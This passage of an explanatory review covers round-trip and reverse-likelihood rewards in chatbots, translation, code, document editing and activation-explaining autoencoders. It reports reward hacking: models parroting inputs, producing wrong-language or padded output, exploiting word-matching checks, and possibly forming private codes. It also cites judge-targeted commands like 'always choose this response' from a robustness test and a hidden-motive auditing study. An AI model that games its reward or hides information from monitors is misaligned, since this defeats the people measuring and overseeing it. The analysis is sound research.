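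| 0 (no training) | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.03% | −6.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 97.1% | 1.0% | −3.06 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 90.9% | 9.1% | −2.79 | 1.42 |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 50.0% | 50.0% | −1.84 | 3.86 |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 9.1% | 90.9% | −0.90 | 7.07 |

The good reply is the most probable at α = 1 and 2, as probable as the garbled one at 3, and a tenth as probable at 4. The average score rises at every step, so it doesn't show that the model has passed its best point.

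Best-of-N can't move a model this far. By a standard bound, the divergence from the forward model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 samples. That lies between the table's divergences for α = 2 and α = 3.

The formula also shows that a KL penalty works like a forward term. Ranking outputs by p(y|x) × q(x|y)^α gives the same order as the two-way score with λ = α/(1 + α). The tie at α = 3 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.75, the same limit that applied to reranking.

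### Why no single penalty is safe

A bad output overtakes a good one when α exceeds

[log p(good|x) − log p(bad|x)] / [log q(x|bad) − log q(x|good)]

The numerator is what the bad output loses in forward probability, and the denominator is what it gains in reverse likelihood. For the garbled reply, the ratio is log 1,000 / log 10, or 3.

The limit depends on the input. Suppose a user's message has 20 words, and the reverse model gives each word a probability of 0.3 after a good reply and 0.99 after an exact copy of the message. Suppose also that the copy is a million times less probable than the good reply under the forward model. The limit is then α = 0.58, and at β = 1 the trained model would prefer the copy by about 23,000 to 1. If the message had five words and the other figures stayed the same, the limit would be 2.3, and the penalty at β = 1 would be strong enough to keep the model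 from preferring the copy.

Longer messages are therefore riskier, unless copying them also becomes much less probable. That seems doubtful, because language models assign high probability to repetition once it has begun. Dividing the reverse likelihood by the number of words in the message removes this dependence on length, but a developer still doesn't know in advance how improbable the worst outputs are.

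### The chatbot that repeated its users

The clearest case of such a collapse is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Zhang and colleagues trained on Reddit exchanges. For reranking, they used two models of 345 million parameters each, one to write replies and one to predict the message from the reply. Choosing among 16 samples instead of decoding greedily raised the share of distinct word pairs in the replies from 26.3% to 45.6% and slightly lowered BLEU. Sampling alone probably accounts for part of the added variety. Human judges liked the reranked replies, perhaps even more than those of real Reddit users, which were often erratic or relied on unfamiliar memes.

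They then used the reverse model's probability for the message as a training reward, minus the average reward over sampled replies. The reward on validation data rose steadily while the model learned to repeat the message, so the failure was not visible in the reward curve alone.

Zhang and colleagues had not seen this with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They suspect that transformers, the design behind current language models, get trapped in local optima because they can represent so much. But copying may have been close to the best solution under this reward, since an exact copy can bring the probability of the input close to 1, the maximum.

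The collapse may have been more likely because Zhang and colleagues define the reward as the probability itself, not its logarithm. In the 20-word example, a copy would receive a reward of 0.82 and a good reply less than a ten-billionth. A bland reply would receive even less, but the difference between the good and bland replies is far too small to steer training. Nearly all of the learning signal would come from replies that are close to copies.

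They mention no KL penalty and leave regularized training to future work. Another obvious safeguard is a copy check, which could subtract points for every word the reply shares with the message. It would stop exact repetition, but not a paraphrase such as "So your trip to Portugal is off and you want to know your options." That reply is fluent and makes the message easy to recover, but it doesn't help the customer. A model could also restate the message in its own words and then add "I'm not sure, sorry." The forward model may find such replies fairly probable, since customer-service staff do write like this, so a KL penalty would offer little protection.

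DialoGPT's reranked replies averaged 17.2 words, compared with 12.2 for greedy decoding and 13.1 for people, perhaps because a longer reply holds more clues to the message. A length limit would curb padding but not copying, since a copy is only as long as the message. It could also favor strings of keywords, since the garbled reply about Lisbon has seven words and the good one has ten.

### A forward term in the reward

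Three years before DialoGPT, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot to raise both forward and reverse likelihood and reported no parroting. They started with a recurrent network trained on about 80 million pairs of turns from film subtitles. The reward for a reply was its log probability under that original network plus the reverse likelihood of the preceding message, each divided by the number of tokens in that reply or message. At first, the chatbot learned the opening tokens of each reply by ordinary prediction and the rest from the reward. The researchers then gradually shortened the opening part until the chatbot learned the whole reply from the reward.

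In the Lisbon example, adding log p(y|x) to the reward changes the optimum to p(y|x)^(1+α) × q(x|y)^α. The good reply is then at least 1,000 times more likely than the garbled one at any α, because the garbled reply is 1,000 times less likely given the input and makes the input only 10 times more likely. A forward term can therefore still favor the good reply when the KL penalty is weak or absent. It can't prevent copying where a copy is a natural reply. People in films answer "See you later" with "See you later", and two copies of an earlier, reranked chatbot got stuck on that line when they talked to each other.

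To get longer conversations, Li and colleagues added a second stage in which two copies of the new chatbot talked to each other. Half of the reward was still the two-way score. A quarter penalized turns likely to draw a dull answer, and a quarter penalized a speaker for repeating its own previous turn. The repetition penalty also discourages parroting, because two speakers that copied each other would each soon repeat their own turns.

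In five-turn conversations, judges preferred the resulting chatbot 72% of the time and a baseline whose replies were reranked by mutual information 12% of the time. For single replies, the split was only 40% to 36%. Since the baseline also used mutual information, most of the improvement probably came from the added terms and the practice in conversation rather than from training on mutual information.

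The chatbot also learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition penalty missed. In one simulated dialogue, the speakers kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". The penalty compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker, so it missed longer cycles like this one. Li and colleagues conclude that no hand-written reward can cover everything that matters in a conversation.

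Their experiment doesn't show whether the transformer caused DialoGPT's collapse, because DialoGPT and the 2016 system also differed in the forward term, the use of logarithms, the gradual start and the second stage. Training a transformer on the 2016 reward, and a recurrent network on DialoGPT's, would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the other differences.

### Round-trip training for translation

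In 2026, Attia and Fikri trained 600-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, on a round-trip reward. They compared the original and returned English sentences by chrF++, BLEU or both. Translations improved, even though copying is an obvious shortcut in round-trip training, as it was in unsupervised translation.

chrF++ works much like the F1 score, but it compares short runs of characters as well as words. A word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit, so the model gets a useful signal even when few whole words match. Averaged over six combinations of language and model size, training on chrF++ alone improved translations out of English by 2.47 points on the same measure, compared with 1.60 for BLEU alone and 2.41 for both together.

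Those gains were measured by comparing the translations with human ones, which the reward never used. With the combined reward, the larger model gained 4.11 points in Russian, 2.69 in Central Aymara, 2.08 in Wolof and 1.33 in Friulian. Copying the English or using a private code shared by the two directions could not have raised these scores, because they depend on matching what a human translator wrote.

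The reward contains no check for copying or for the wrong language. The choice of which leg to train may have prevented a collapse. Attia and Fikri describe training on the return leg, so an update makes good English reconstructions more probable, given the translations the model sampled. It doesn't directly make a translation more probable because it is easy to translate back. The same network handles both directions, which would explain how training it to translate from Wolof could improve its translation into Wolof. A special token also specifies the output language. Attia and Fikri don't test these explanations, for instance by training the outward leg on the same reward.

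The KL penalty is a less likely explanation. Its coefficient was 0.04, and the training algorithm rescales rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 across outputs for the same input. If that scaling stayed fixed, the odds between two outputs whose rewards differ by one standard deviation could shift by a factor of e^25, or about 70 billion, at the optimum.

The penalty also limited only how fast the model could drift from its starting point, not how far, because the algorithm replaced the reference model p with the current model every 16 steps. If each 16-step stretch reached its optimum, k stretches starting from p would produce p(y|x) × exp(k × r(x, y)/β), the same result as training once with a penalty k times weaker. Sixteen steps are too few to reach an optimum, but the algorithm replaced the reference 500 times over the 8,000 steps in the validation curves.

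Attia and Fikri checked for nonsense by scoring the translations with a separate language model for each language. The average log probability rose by between 0.14 and 0.27 in all four languages, so the text did not become less fluent. This check can't detect fluent mistranslations. In one Russian example, the source describes a canyon with "It's not the beach, but it's not a forest either." The original model left the sentence out, while the trained model included it but mistranslated it to say that the canyon is "also the forest". A measure based on matching characters still gives the added sentence most of the credit a correct translation would get.

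A reward that compares meaning should do better on such errors. In *Learning to Translate by Translating*, Liu, Yin and colleagues train a language model on round trips with a reward intended to capture meaning, again without human translations. They report a relative improvement of 80.42% over the base model, a figure that depends heavily on how badly the base model translated.

### Checks for language and coverage

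*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an explicit check can matter. Its reward came from MetricX, a model that rates a translation from −25 to 0 using only the source and the translation. Although this was not a reverse score, the degenerate outputs were similar, including translations that only repeated or paraphrased the source in its own language. Training LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 raised the share of its translations in the wrong language from 7.7% to 92.4%.

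They first added a language detector and gave every output in the wrong language the minimum reward. This cut the share of wrong-language outputs to 4.0%, but the translations were now too long, averaging 79 tokens, compared with 62 for human references. On translations from seven test languages, the trained model scored 12.4 on a version of BLEU, below the untrained model's 15.7.

The second check pairs up words with the same meaning in the source and the translation. A translation loses points for source words without a counterpart and for extra words. With both checks, the average length fell to 65 tokens and BLEU rose to 18.1. The word-matching check did more than a length limit could, because it also penalizes omissions. But the model could also exploit this check by mixing source words into the translation, since a copied word matches itself perfectly. The researchers therefore used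 a second detector to remove foreign passages before matching the words.

A learned metric would not have revealed the padding. xCOMET, another model that rates translations, scored the version with only the language check at 70.8 and the version with both checks at 70.3. On two language pairs, human judges preferred the final model to the untrained one in 42% and 51% of cases, and rated another 34% and 39% as ties.

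### FLIP without a penalty

Wang and colleagues also used FLIP as a training reward, with the KL coefficient set to zero. They trained OLMo3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 12,000 real chatbot prompts and sampled eight responses to each. A small model served as the reverse model or, for comparison, as an ordinary judge that rated each response. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the five benchmarks and the average over all five.

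| Training reward | IFEval | GPQA (science) | Minerva (mathematics) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.4 | 44.9 | 89.1 | 62.3 |
| Judge, 1.7 billion parameters | 78.0 | 42.9 | 91.8 | 63.5 |
| FLIP, 1.7 billion | 81.3 | 43.1 | 92.3 | 64.6 |
| Judge, 4 billion | 78.2 | 44.6 | 91.8 | 64.1 |
| FLIP, 4 billion | 78.6 | 46.4 | 93.0 | 64.9 |

FLIP raised the average score by about 2.5 points over the starting model, and the judges raised it by about 1.5, so the advantage of working backward is about one point. With the smaller reward model, well over half of that advantage came from IFEval. All five benchmarks have answers that can be checked, so they provide little evidence about the open-ended requests that made up the training data.

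Without a KL penalty, the optimum depends only on the reward, so a model trained for long enough could end up producing whatever output earns the highest reward. Wang and colleagues looked for parroting by comparing responses to another set of instructions before and after 400 training steps. The share that repeated the whole prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that repeated part of it fell from 29.3% to 20.3%. The share that paraphrased the prompt stayed about the same, at 34.3% before and 35.3% after.

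They argue that repeating the prompt brings no direct reward, because the reverse model infers an instruction from the whole response instead of copying the repeated text. This differs from DialoGPT, whose reverse model assigned a probability to the user's exact words. But the run was also short. Its 400 steps, at 24 prompts each, covered 9,600 prompts, less than one pass through the data. So few steps may not bring a model close to an optimum that lies far from where it started, so the absence of parroting at step 400 doesn't show that it would stay absent with more training.

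Wang and colleagues also saw no growth in response length. The limit of 16,384 tokens was too high to explain this for ordinary chat. They suggest that extra text raises the score only if it is on topic, because a digression would lead the reverse model to predict a different instruction. Padding that stays on topic, such as a restatement of every requirement, could still raise the score.

In a separate test on their main benchmark, Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the instruction, written by GPT-5 mini, into a randomly chosen rejected response. They also tried commands aimed at judges, such as "always choose this response". Accuracy fell under attack, but FLIP stayed ahead of the judging methods at every model size. FLIP had started well ahead, so this doesn't show that it lost the least accuracy. A more direct measure would be how often the doctored response won.

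The paraphrase is also a weak attack on a score that counts matching words, because a reverse model that repeats it still misses much of the instruction's original wording. An exact copy of the instruction should raise the score more. Wang and colleagues left out exact copies because a simple filter can detect them, but during training such a filter helps only if it is part of the reward.

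## What can a round-trip test of translation, code or documents show?

A round trip can also test a finished system, without the score being used for training. The system is then less likely to copy the input or use a private code than if it were trained on a round-trip reward, but the score still combines the errors of the outward and return steps.

### What a pass or a fail means

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, used free online translators to show that both good and bad round-trip results can mislead. "Select this link to look at our home page" came back from Italian as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page", although the Italian was acceptable apart from a possible gender error. "Tit for tat" came back from Portuguese unchanged, although the Portuguese, "melharuco para o tat", was meaningless.

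A failed round trip shows that at least one of the two steps went wrong, but not which one. This holds only if the task is reversible and the comparison accepts paraphrases, since even two good human translators wouldn't restore the original word for word. A successful round trip shows less, because the second step may have canceled or repaired an error made in the first, or the first step may have left the text unchanged.

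Partial scores are just as ambiguous. Suppose a document contains 100 facts, and 81 of them survive the trip. It is tempting to take the square root and conclude that each leg preserved 90%. That is right only if the legs are equally lossy and their errors are independent, so that the return leg is equally likely to damage a fact whether or not the outward leg already has. Other combinations give the same result:

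| What happened | Preserved by the outward leg | Preserved by the return leg, given a perfect output | Preserved by the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent damage | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Damage only on the way back | 100% | 81% | 81% |
| Equal damage, never to the same fact | 90.5% | 90.5% | 81% |
| Equal damage, always to the same facts | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Return leg repairs half the damage | 62% | 100% | 81% |

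If the return leg didn't repair or cancel any errors from the outward leg, each leg preserved at least 81%. Otherwise, the score sets no lower limit on how much the outward leg preserved, and that leg is usually the one that matters to the user.

Sending two systems' outputs through the same reverse model can also show how their outward legs compare. If errors are independent and the reverse model repairs nothing, each round-trip score is the outward leg's preservation rate multiplied by the return leg's. If system A's round trips preserve 81% and system B's preserve 72%, B's outward leg preserved eight-ninths as much as A's, whatever the reverse model's rate. The individual rates remain unknown, because a better outward leg with a worse return leg would give the same product. Finding them requires checking one of the legs directly, for instance by having a bilingual reader examine a sample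 of the outputs.

### Why translation studies disagree

Machine translation researchers distrusted round-trip tests long before anyone measured how misleading they were. Huang warned in 1990 that the results were unreliable.

Somers tested this by having five online systems translate four texts of about 100 sentences each, then translate the results back. If round trips were informative, the back-translations' scores against the original texts should have correlated with the outward translations' scores against human references. Across the 20 pairs of scores, the correlation was −0.04 for BLEU and 0.61 for an F-score based on matching words, which Somers considered "nowhere near useful". For two of the texts, the system with the best outward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

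Somers blamed word-for-word translation, which the systems fell back on when they couldn't analyze a sentence. This produced poor German, but translating it back could restore much the same English. One garbled result, which began "Everyone of which here delighted become us", still scored 59 out of 100 on BLEU. A second experiment compared three easy texts with three hard ones and found correlations of −0.31 and 0.59, though six texts are too few for either figure to mean much. Somers concluded that round trips were useless, but added that human ratings might give a different answer.

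In *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation* (2010), Aiken and Park used Google Translate to turn ten English passages into Korean and back, and an English speaker rated how understandable the results were. These ratings correlated at 0.65 with ratings of one-way translations. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) cites this result as partly rehabilitating the method. But the one-way translations were from human-written Korean into English, so they tested the return direction and not Google's translation into Korean, which is what a user of the round trip wants to check. The correlation is also barely higher than the 0.61 that Somers had dismissed.

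*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a better explanation of the early failures. Statistical translation systems, the main type before neural networks, often copied words they didn't know into the output. An English word left in a German sentence lowers the outward score, but it still matches the original after the sentence is translated back into English. Zhuo and colleagues built statistical systems for six translation directions and compared versions that copied unknown words with versions that dropped them. The correlation between round-trip and outward BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 with copying, and between 0.99 and 1.00 without it.

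The second set of figures probably overstates how well the method works. Zhuo and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which measures only how well two rankings agree, and without copying it ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. For German to English, τ was 0.20 even though the linear correlation was 1.00. One or two systems with extreme scores can produce that combination, even if the round trip ranks the rest poorly.

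For neural systems, Zhuo and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a language pair's outward score from two round trips, one starting in each language. Its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the system and the metric. Some of this agreement may arise because some languages are much harder to translate than others. When they grouped the pairs by how much training data the languages have, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.98. The actual scores also came from automatic metrics, not human ratings.

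The result of a round-trip test also depends on how the original and returned sentences are compared. In *Revisiting Round-trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) argue that BLEU was never a suitable basis for the early negative verdict. They compared the sentences' meanings instead, and their scores agreed with human judgments better than the 2019 competition entries for rating translations without references. Crone, Power and Weldon (2021) tested a similar idea in *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*. It fell short of the best methods but looked promising for some language pairs.

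### Testing language models in many languages

When a model translates English text into another language and back, a judge can compare the two English texts without reading the other language. This helps when no available model reads that language well. Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models on 29 languages this way, using judge models from three companies. Translation quality closely followed how common a language is on the web, with a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale.

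*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared the round-trip scores of six model variants with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. The rank correlation was 0.94, which for six variants means the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. This is good evidence that round trips can order models sensibly, but it covers only three models, each with and without extended reasoning. The votes were also on answers in general, not translations.

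Their main benchmark makes it even harder to trace an error to one translation, because each text passes through four languages before returning to English. On a chain of Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, 78.5% of Gemini 3 Flash's results passed, compared with 98% on a chain of Central European languages. If each of the five translations independently preserved 90% of the content, only 59% would remain at the end.

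Skorobogat and colleagues also tested idioms, ambiguous words and shifts of tone, where translating back into English might correct a bad translation and so hide it. The models ranked in much the same order as on the main benchmark, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96, and the researchers conclude that current models largely reproduce awkward wording instead of correcting it. The similar rankings don't establish this, because both sets of scores come from the final English. If every model corrected errors to a similar extent when translating back, the rankings would still agree.

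Translating a text back into its original language can easily hide grammatical mistakes. M-GATE's separate grammar test includes a Finnish sentence, written by linguists, that means "We were supposed to go to Thailand" but uses "Thaimaaseen" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan". A translation with this mistake would come back as flawless English. Models can't be relied on to notice such mistakes either. The best model scored only 0.36 at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the linguists had chosen sentences that fooled other models.

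### Running the code

A computer can check whether code produced by a round trip works. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had a model describe a stretch of code in at most 128 characters. They replaced the code with a comment containing the description, and the same model wrote the missing code. The round trip succeeded if the program passed its unit tests, which run parts of a program on chosen inputs and check the results.

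Running the code is a better test than comparing its text, because very different programs can do the same thing and one wrong character can break a program. In one example, the original code read the oldest item in a queue without removing it. The description included the phrase "discard the oldest element", and the regenerated code removed the item. The program still behaved correctly because the queue had a fixed length and would have dropped that item anyway.

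Text similarity can also hide large differences between models. In a second task, models described a change to some code and then made the change again from their own description. Gemini Pro reproduced the change exactly in 12.9% of cases and the smaller Gemini Nano 2 in 5.2%, but their BLEU scores were 73.7 and 72.3. Most of the code stays the same in an edit, so a model that changes nothing scores well on BLEU. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because it rejects correct code that is written differently. Allamanis and colleagues used it only because this task had no unit tests.

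A reverse model may also guess the missing code from its surroundings, without using the description. Forward lift measures how much the description helps. It is the round-trip success rate minus the success rate when the description is replaced with "TODO: Implement." On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, DeepSeekCoder succeeded in 40.2% of round trips and had a lift of 30.4 points, so it succeeded in about 10% with the placeholder. The weakest model, PaLM 2-S, succeeded in 8.3% and had a lift of −0.2, which means its descriptions didn't help at all. The same control would work for translation or documents wherever the reverse model has other clues to the input.

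Across seven models, the round-trip success rate correlated at 0.96 with the usual HumanEval score, which measures how often a model solves a problem from a human-written description. The correlation was also 0.96 on a set of data science problems. The round trip also requires the model to write a good description, so a model that programs well but describes code badly would score too low. Allamanis and colleagues used the same model for both steps to avoid blaming one model for another's poor descriptions, but this doesn't show which step failed.

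Because the method needs no human-written descriptions, the researchers could also apply it to 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source projects. Success rates varied widely between projects, which suggests that a single benchmark of short problems is a poor predictor of how a model will do on a particular codebase. The researchers first discarded any code whose removal left the test results unchanged, about 40% of the samples, since a model could have passed those tests by writing nothing. Unit tests can still miss errors in the code that remains. If no test uses an empty list, a regenerated function that crashes on an empty list can still pass.

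### Mathematics in formal language

A similar check could help with mathematics written for proof checkers such as Lean. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the English one. Translating the formal statement back into English makes it possible to compare the two English versions, although this second translation may hide mistakes by correcting them, especially in famous results. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A formal version that leaves out "positive" is false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. But a model that recognizes the theorem may well put "positive" back when translating it into English.

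A round trip that starts from a formal statement would allow a stricter comparison. A model could describe the statement in English and translate the description back into a formal statement, and the proof checker could look for a proof that the two formal statements are equivalent. The proof would have to be limited to simple steps. Any two true statements imply each other in ordinary logic, so without this limit Fermat's last theorem could be proved equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4.

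### Editing documents and undoing the edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) extended round-trip tests to office work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, some related files that the task doesn't require, and 5 to 10 pairs of instructions, one to change the document and one to reverse the change. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in order of date.

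The model carries out each instruction in a new session, so it can't look back at the original. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, a program compares the document with the original. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each field. For recipes, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams doesn't. They found general-purpose measures much less sensitive. On pairs of documents of similar length, GPT-5.4's scores as a judge correlated at only 0.47 with the specialized scores.

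On average, the 19 models lost half the content over 20 edits. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, lost about a quarter. The table shows these three and two others, with a prediction of how much content would remain if every round trip preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Actual after ten | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more in one trip |
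|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72.2 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55.0 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 55.6 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39.4 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |

All five did better than predicted, probably in part because the damage was uneven. If half the documents survived every trip intact and the other half kept 88.6% of their content each time, the average would be 94.3% after one trip and 65% after ten, not 56%. Laban and colleagues found that sudden large losses accounted for about 80% of the damage. A model that loses a quarter of the content on average may leave many documents almost untouched and ruin others. Results after one trip also predicted the final ranking poorly, since GPT-5 began slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 and finished almost 16 points behind.

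Results also varied greatly by field. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

### Did the models do the edits?

A model that always returned the document unchanged would get a perfect score on DELEGATE-52. Laban and colleagues made this less likely by choosing edits that transform the existing text. They excluded edits that only add material, because deleting the addition would restore the original.

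They also had GPT-5.4 judge whether the model had attempted the instruction, successfully or not, in each of 12,409 individual edits. The model had fully or partly attempted it in 93.8% of cases. Unchanged documents, empty responses and unrelated content together made up 3.0%. Even among edits from the trips with the lowest scores, 82.3% were attempts, so most of the low scores reflect failed attempts rather than skipped instructions.

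Partial attempts are a bigger concern because they made up 16.7% of the edits and a half-finished change is usually easier to undo. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may therefore be slightly too high. The sample deliberately covered low, middling and high scores, so these percentages don't apply directly to the whole benchmark. The check is separate from the score, so a model trained on the score could learn to skip the edits, as Laban and colleagues warn.

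They think an error on the return leg is very unlikely to exactly cancel one on the outward leg, because language models' errors are partly random. But a consistent mistake can cancel itself, as with the translator that swapped left and right. In the accounting task that converts a ledger's amounts to euros, a model that used the same wrong exchange rate in both directions would restore every figure.

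The headline figure doesn't measure how much damage a user would see after 20 ordinary edits. Half of the edits in the test only undo the other half, and the score can't show which half did more damage. Microsoft's later *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and a diagnostic tool, not a measure of task success, user outcomes or a model's overall ability. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits, and below 1% on average for Python.

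Microsoft adds that commercial products can reduce such losses with repeated checks and specialized tools. The original study gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The researchers caution that this simple setup doesn't represent products built for a particular kind of work.

The scores also cover only models available by March 2026. Within OpenAI's GPT family, the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 over the 16 months between the tested versions, so newer models may well lose less. Testing them would require repeating the check for skipped edits, because a model could also score higher by changing less of the document.

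## What does training on reconstruction do to explanations of a model's activations?

Nobody can check a description of a language model's internal state by reading it against the original, as a bilingual reader can with a translation, because the state is a long list of numbers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a round trip instead. One model describes the state in words, another rebuilds the numbers from the words, and training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. Many of these descriptions also contain claims about the text that produced the state, and researchers can check those claims. NLAs therefore show how reconstruction accuracy and the truth of the descriptions each change when training rewards only reconstruction.

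### From numbers to words and back

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called an activation, which depends on the token and the text before it. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the list has 3,584 numbers. Later layers use these numbers to predict the next token, so the activation holds much of what the model has computed about the text so far.

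Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced NLAs in May 2026. The method, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses three copies of one language model. The first copy reads a text and supplies an activation x, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The second copy, the verbalizer, is the forward model. It receives x in its prompt, in the place where the numbers for an ordinary word would go, and writes a description y of four or five short passages. The third copy, the reconstructor, is the reverse model. It reads only the description and produces a list of numbers x'. The reward for the verbalizer is

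r(x, y) = −‖x − x'‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists with a minus sign. This is a reverse likelihood in another form. If the reverse model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width σ centered on x', then log q(x|y) equals −‖x − x'‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant.

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The reconstructor learns at the same time by ordinary regression, adjusting its output toward the original activation. Progress is reported as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

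FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x'‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing x̄ every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. FVE only measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, so a score of 0.7 would not mean that 70% of the description was true.

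### Why the descriptions are in English

The reward doesn't require readable text. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising, as one would expect if the two jointly trained models were developing a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start, a round of ordinary training on examples before the reinforcement learning. To create the examples, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, with the last feature always about the final token. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

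During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style it had learned from the summaries. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their descriptions kept the format of the warm start, but the writing got steadily worse.

### More informative descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew a fact the activation should contain, such as a trait of the user that the conversation implied. Scores rose during training on all five tests for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the higher scores don't show that the descriptions revealed anything hidden.

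*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives better evidence of hidden information. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B, another small open model, had to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a piece of prose or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations evidently held information that the model didn't use when answering directly.

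Descriptions can also help an auditor. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one. An auditor can benefit from a description that is wrong in places because it can check the leads and discard the false ones.

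More training didn't always make the descriptions more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every test score improved over the first 100 iterations. By iteration 500, the reconstruction reward was still rising, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing the period of a text and the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction had displaced details useful to an auditor.

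### Looking for a private code

If the verbalizer hides information in its choice of words or the order of its passages, rewriting the description should destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered their passages and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but a short summary also leaves out ordinary content.

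Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test measured how far changing a description moved the reconstruction, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (as far as using a different activation's description would move it). A paraphrase by a model outside the NLA moved it by a median of 0.021. Shuffling all the words moved it by 0.152, which Denamganaï takes as a sign that any shared convention lies in word order. But the meaning of plain English also depends on word order, so the result could occur without such a convention. About one paraphrase in 20 moved the reconstruction by more than 0.25, for no reason visible to a reader.

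Passing these tests is good evidence against a code in the wording, but the tests can't detect a code in the claims. If a verbalizer described every text about Korean history as a cookbook, the French translation would also describe a cookbook, and a reconstructor that had learned this pairing could still rebuild the right activation.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, the description of one activation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and not relying on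 single claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reward favored true claims by deleting claims one at a time and measuring the reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one on a related subject increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns held on average but were too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were false.

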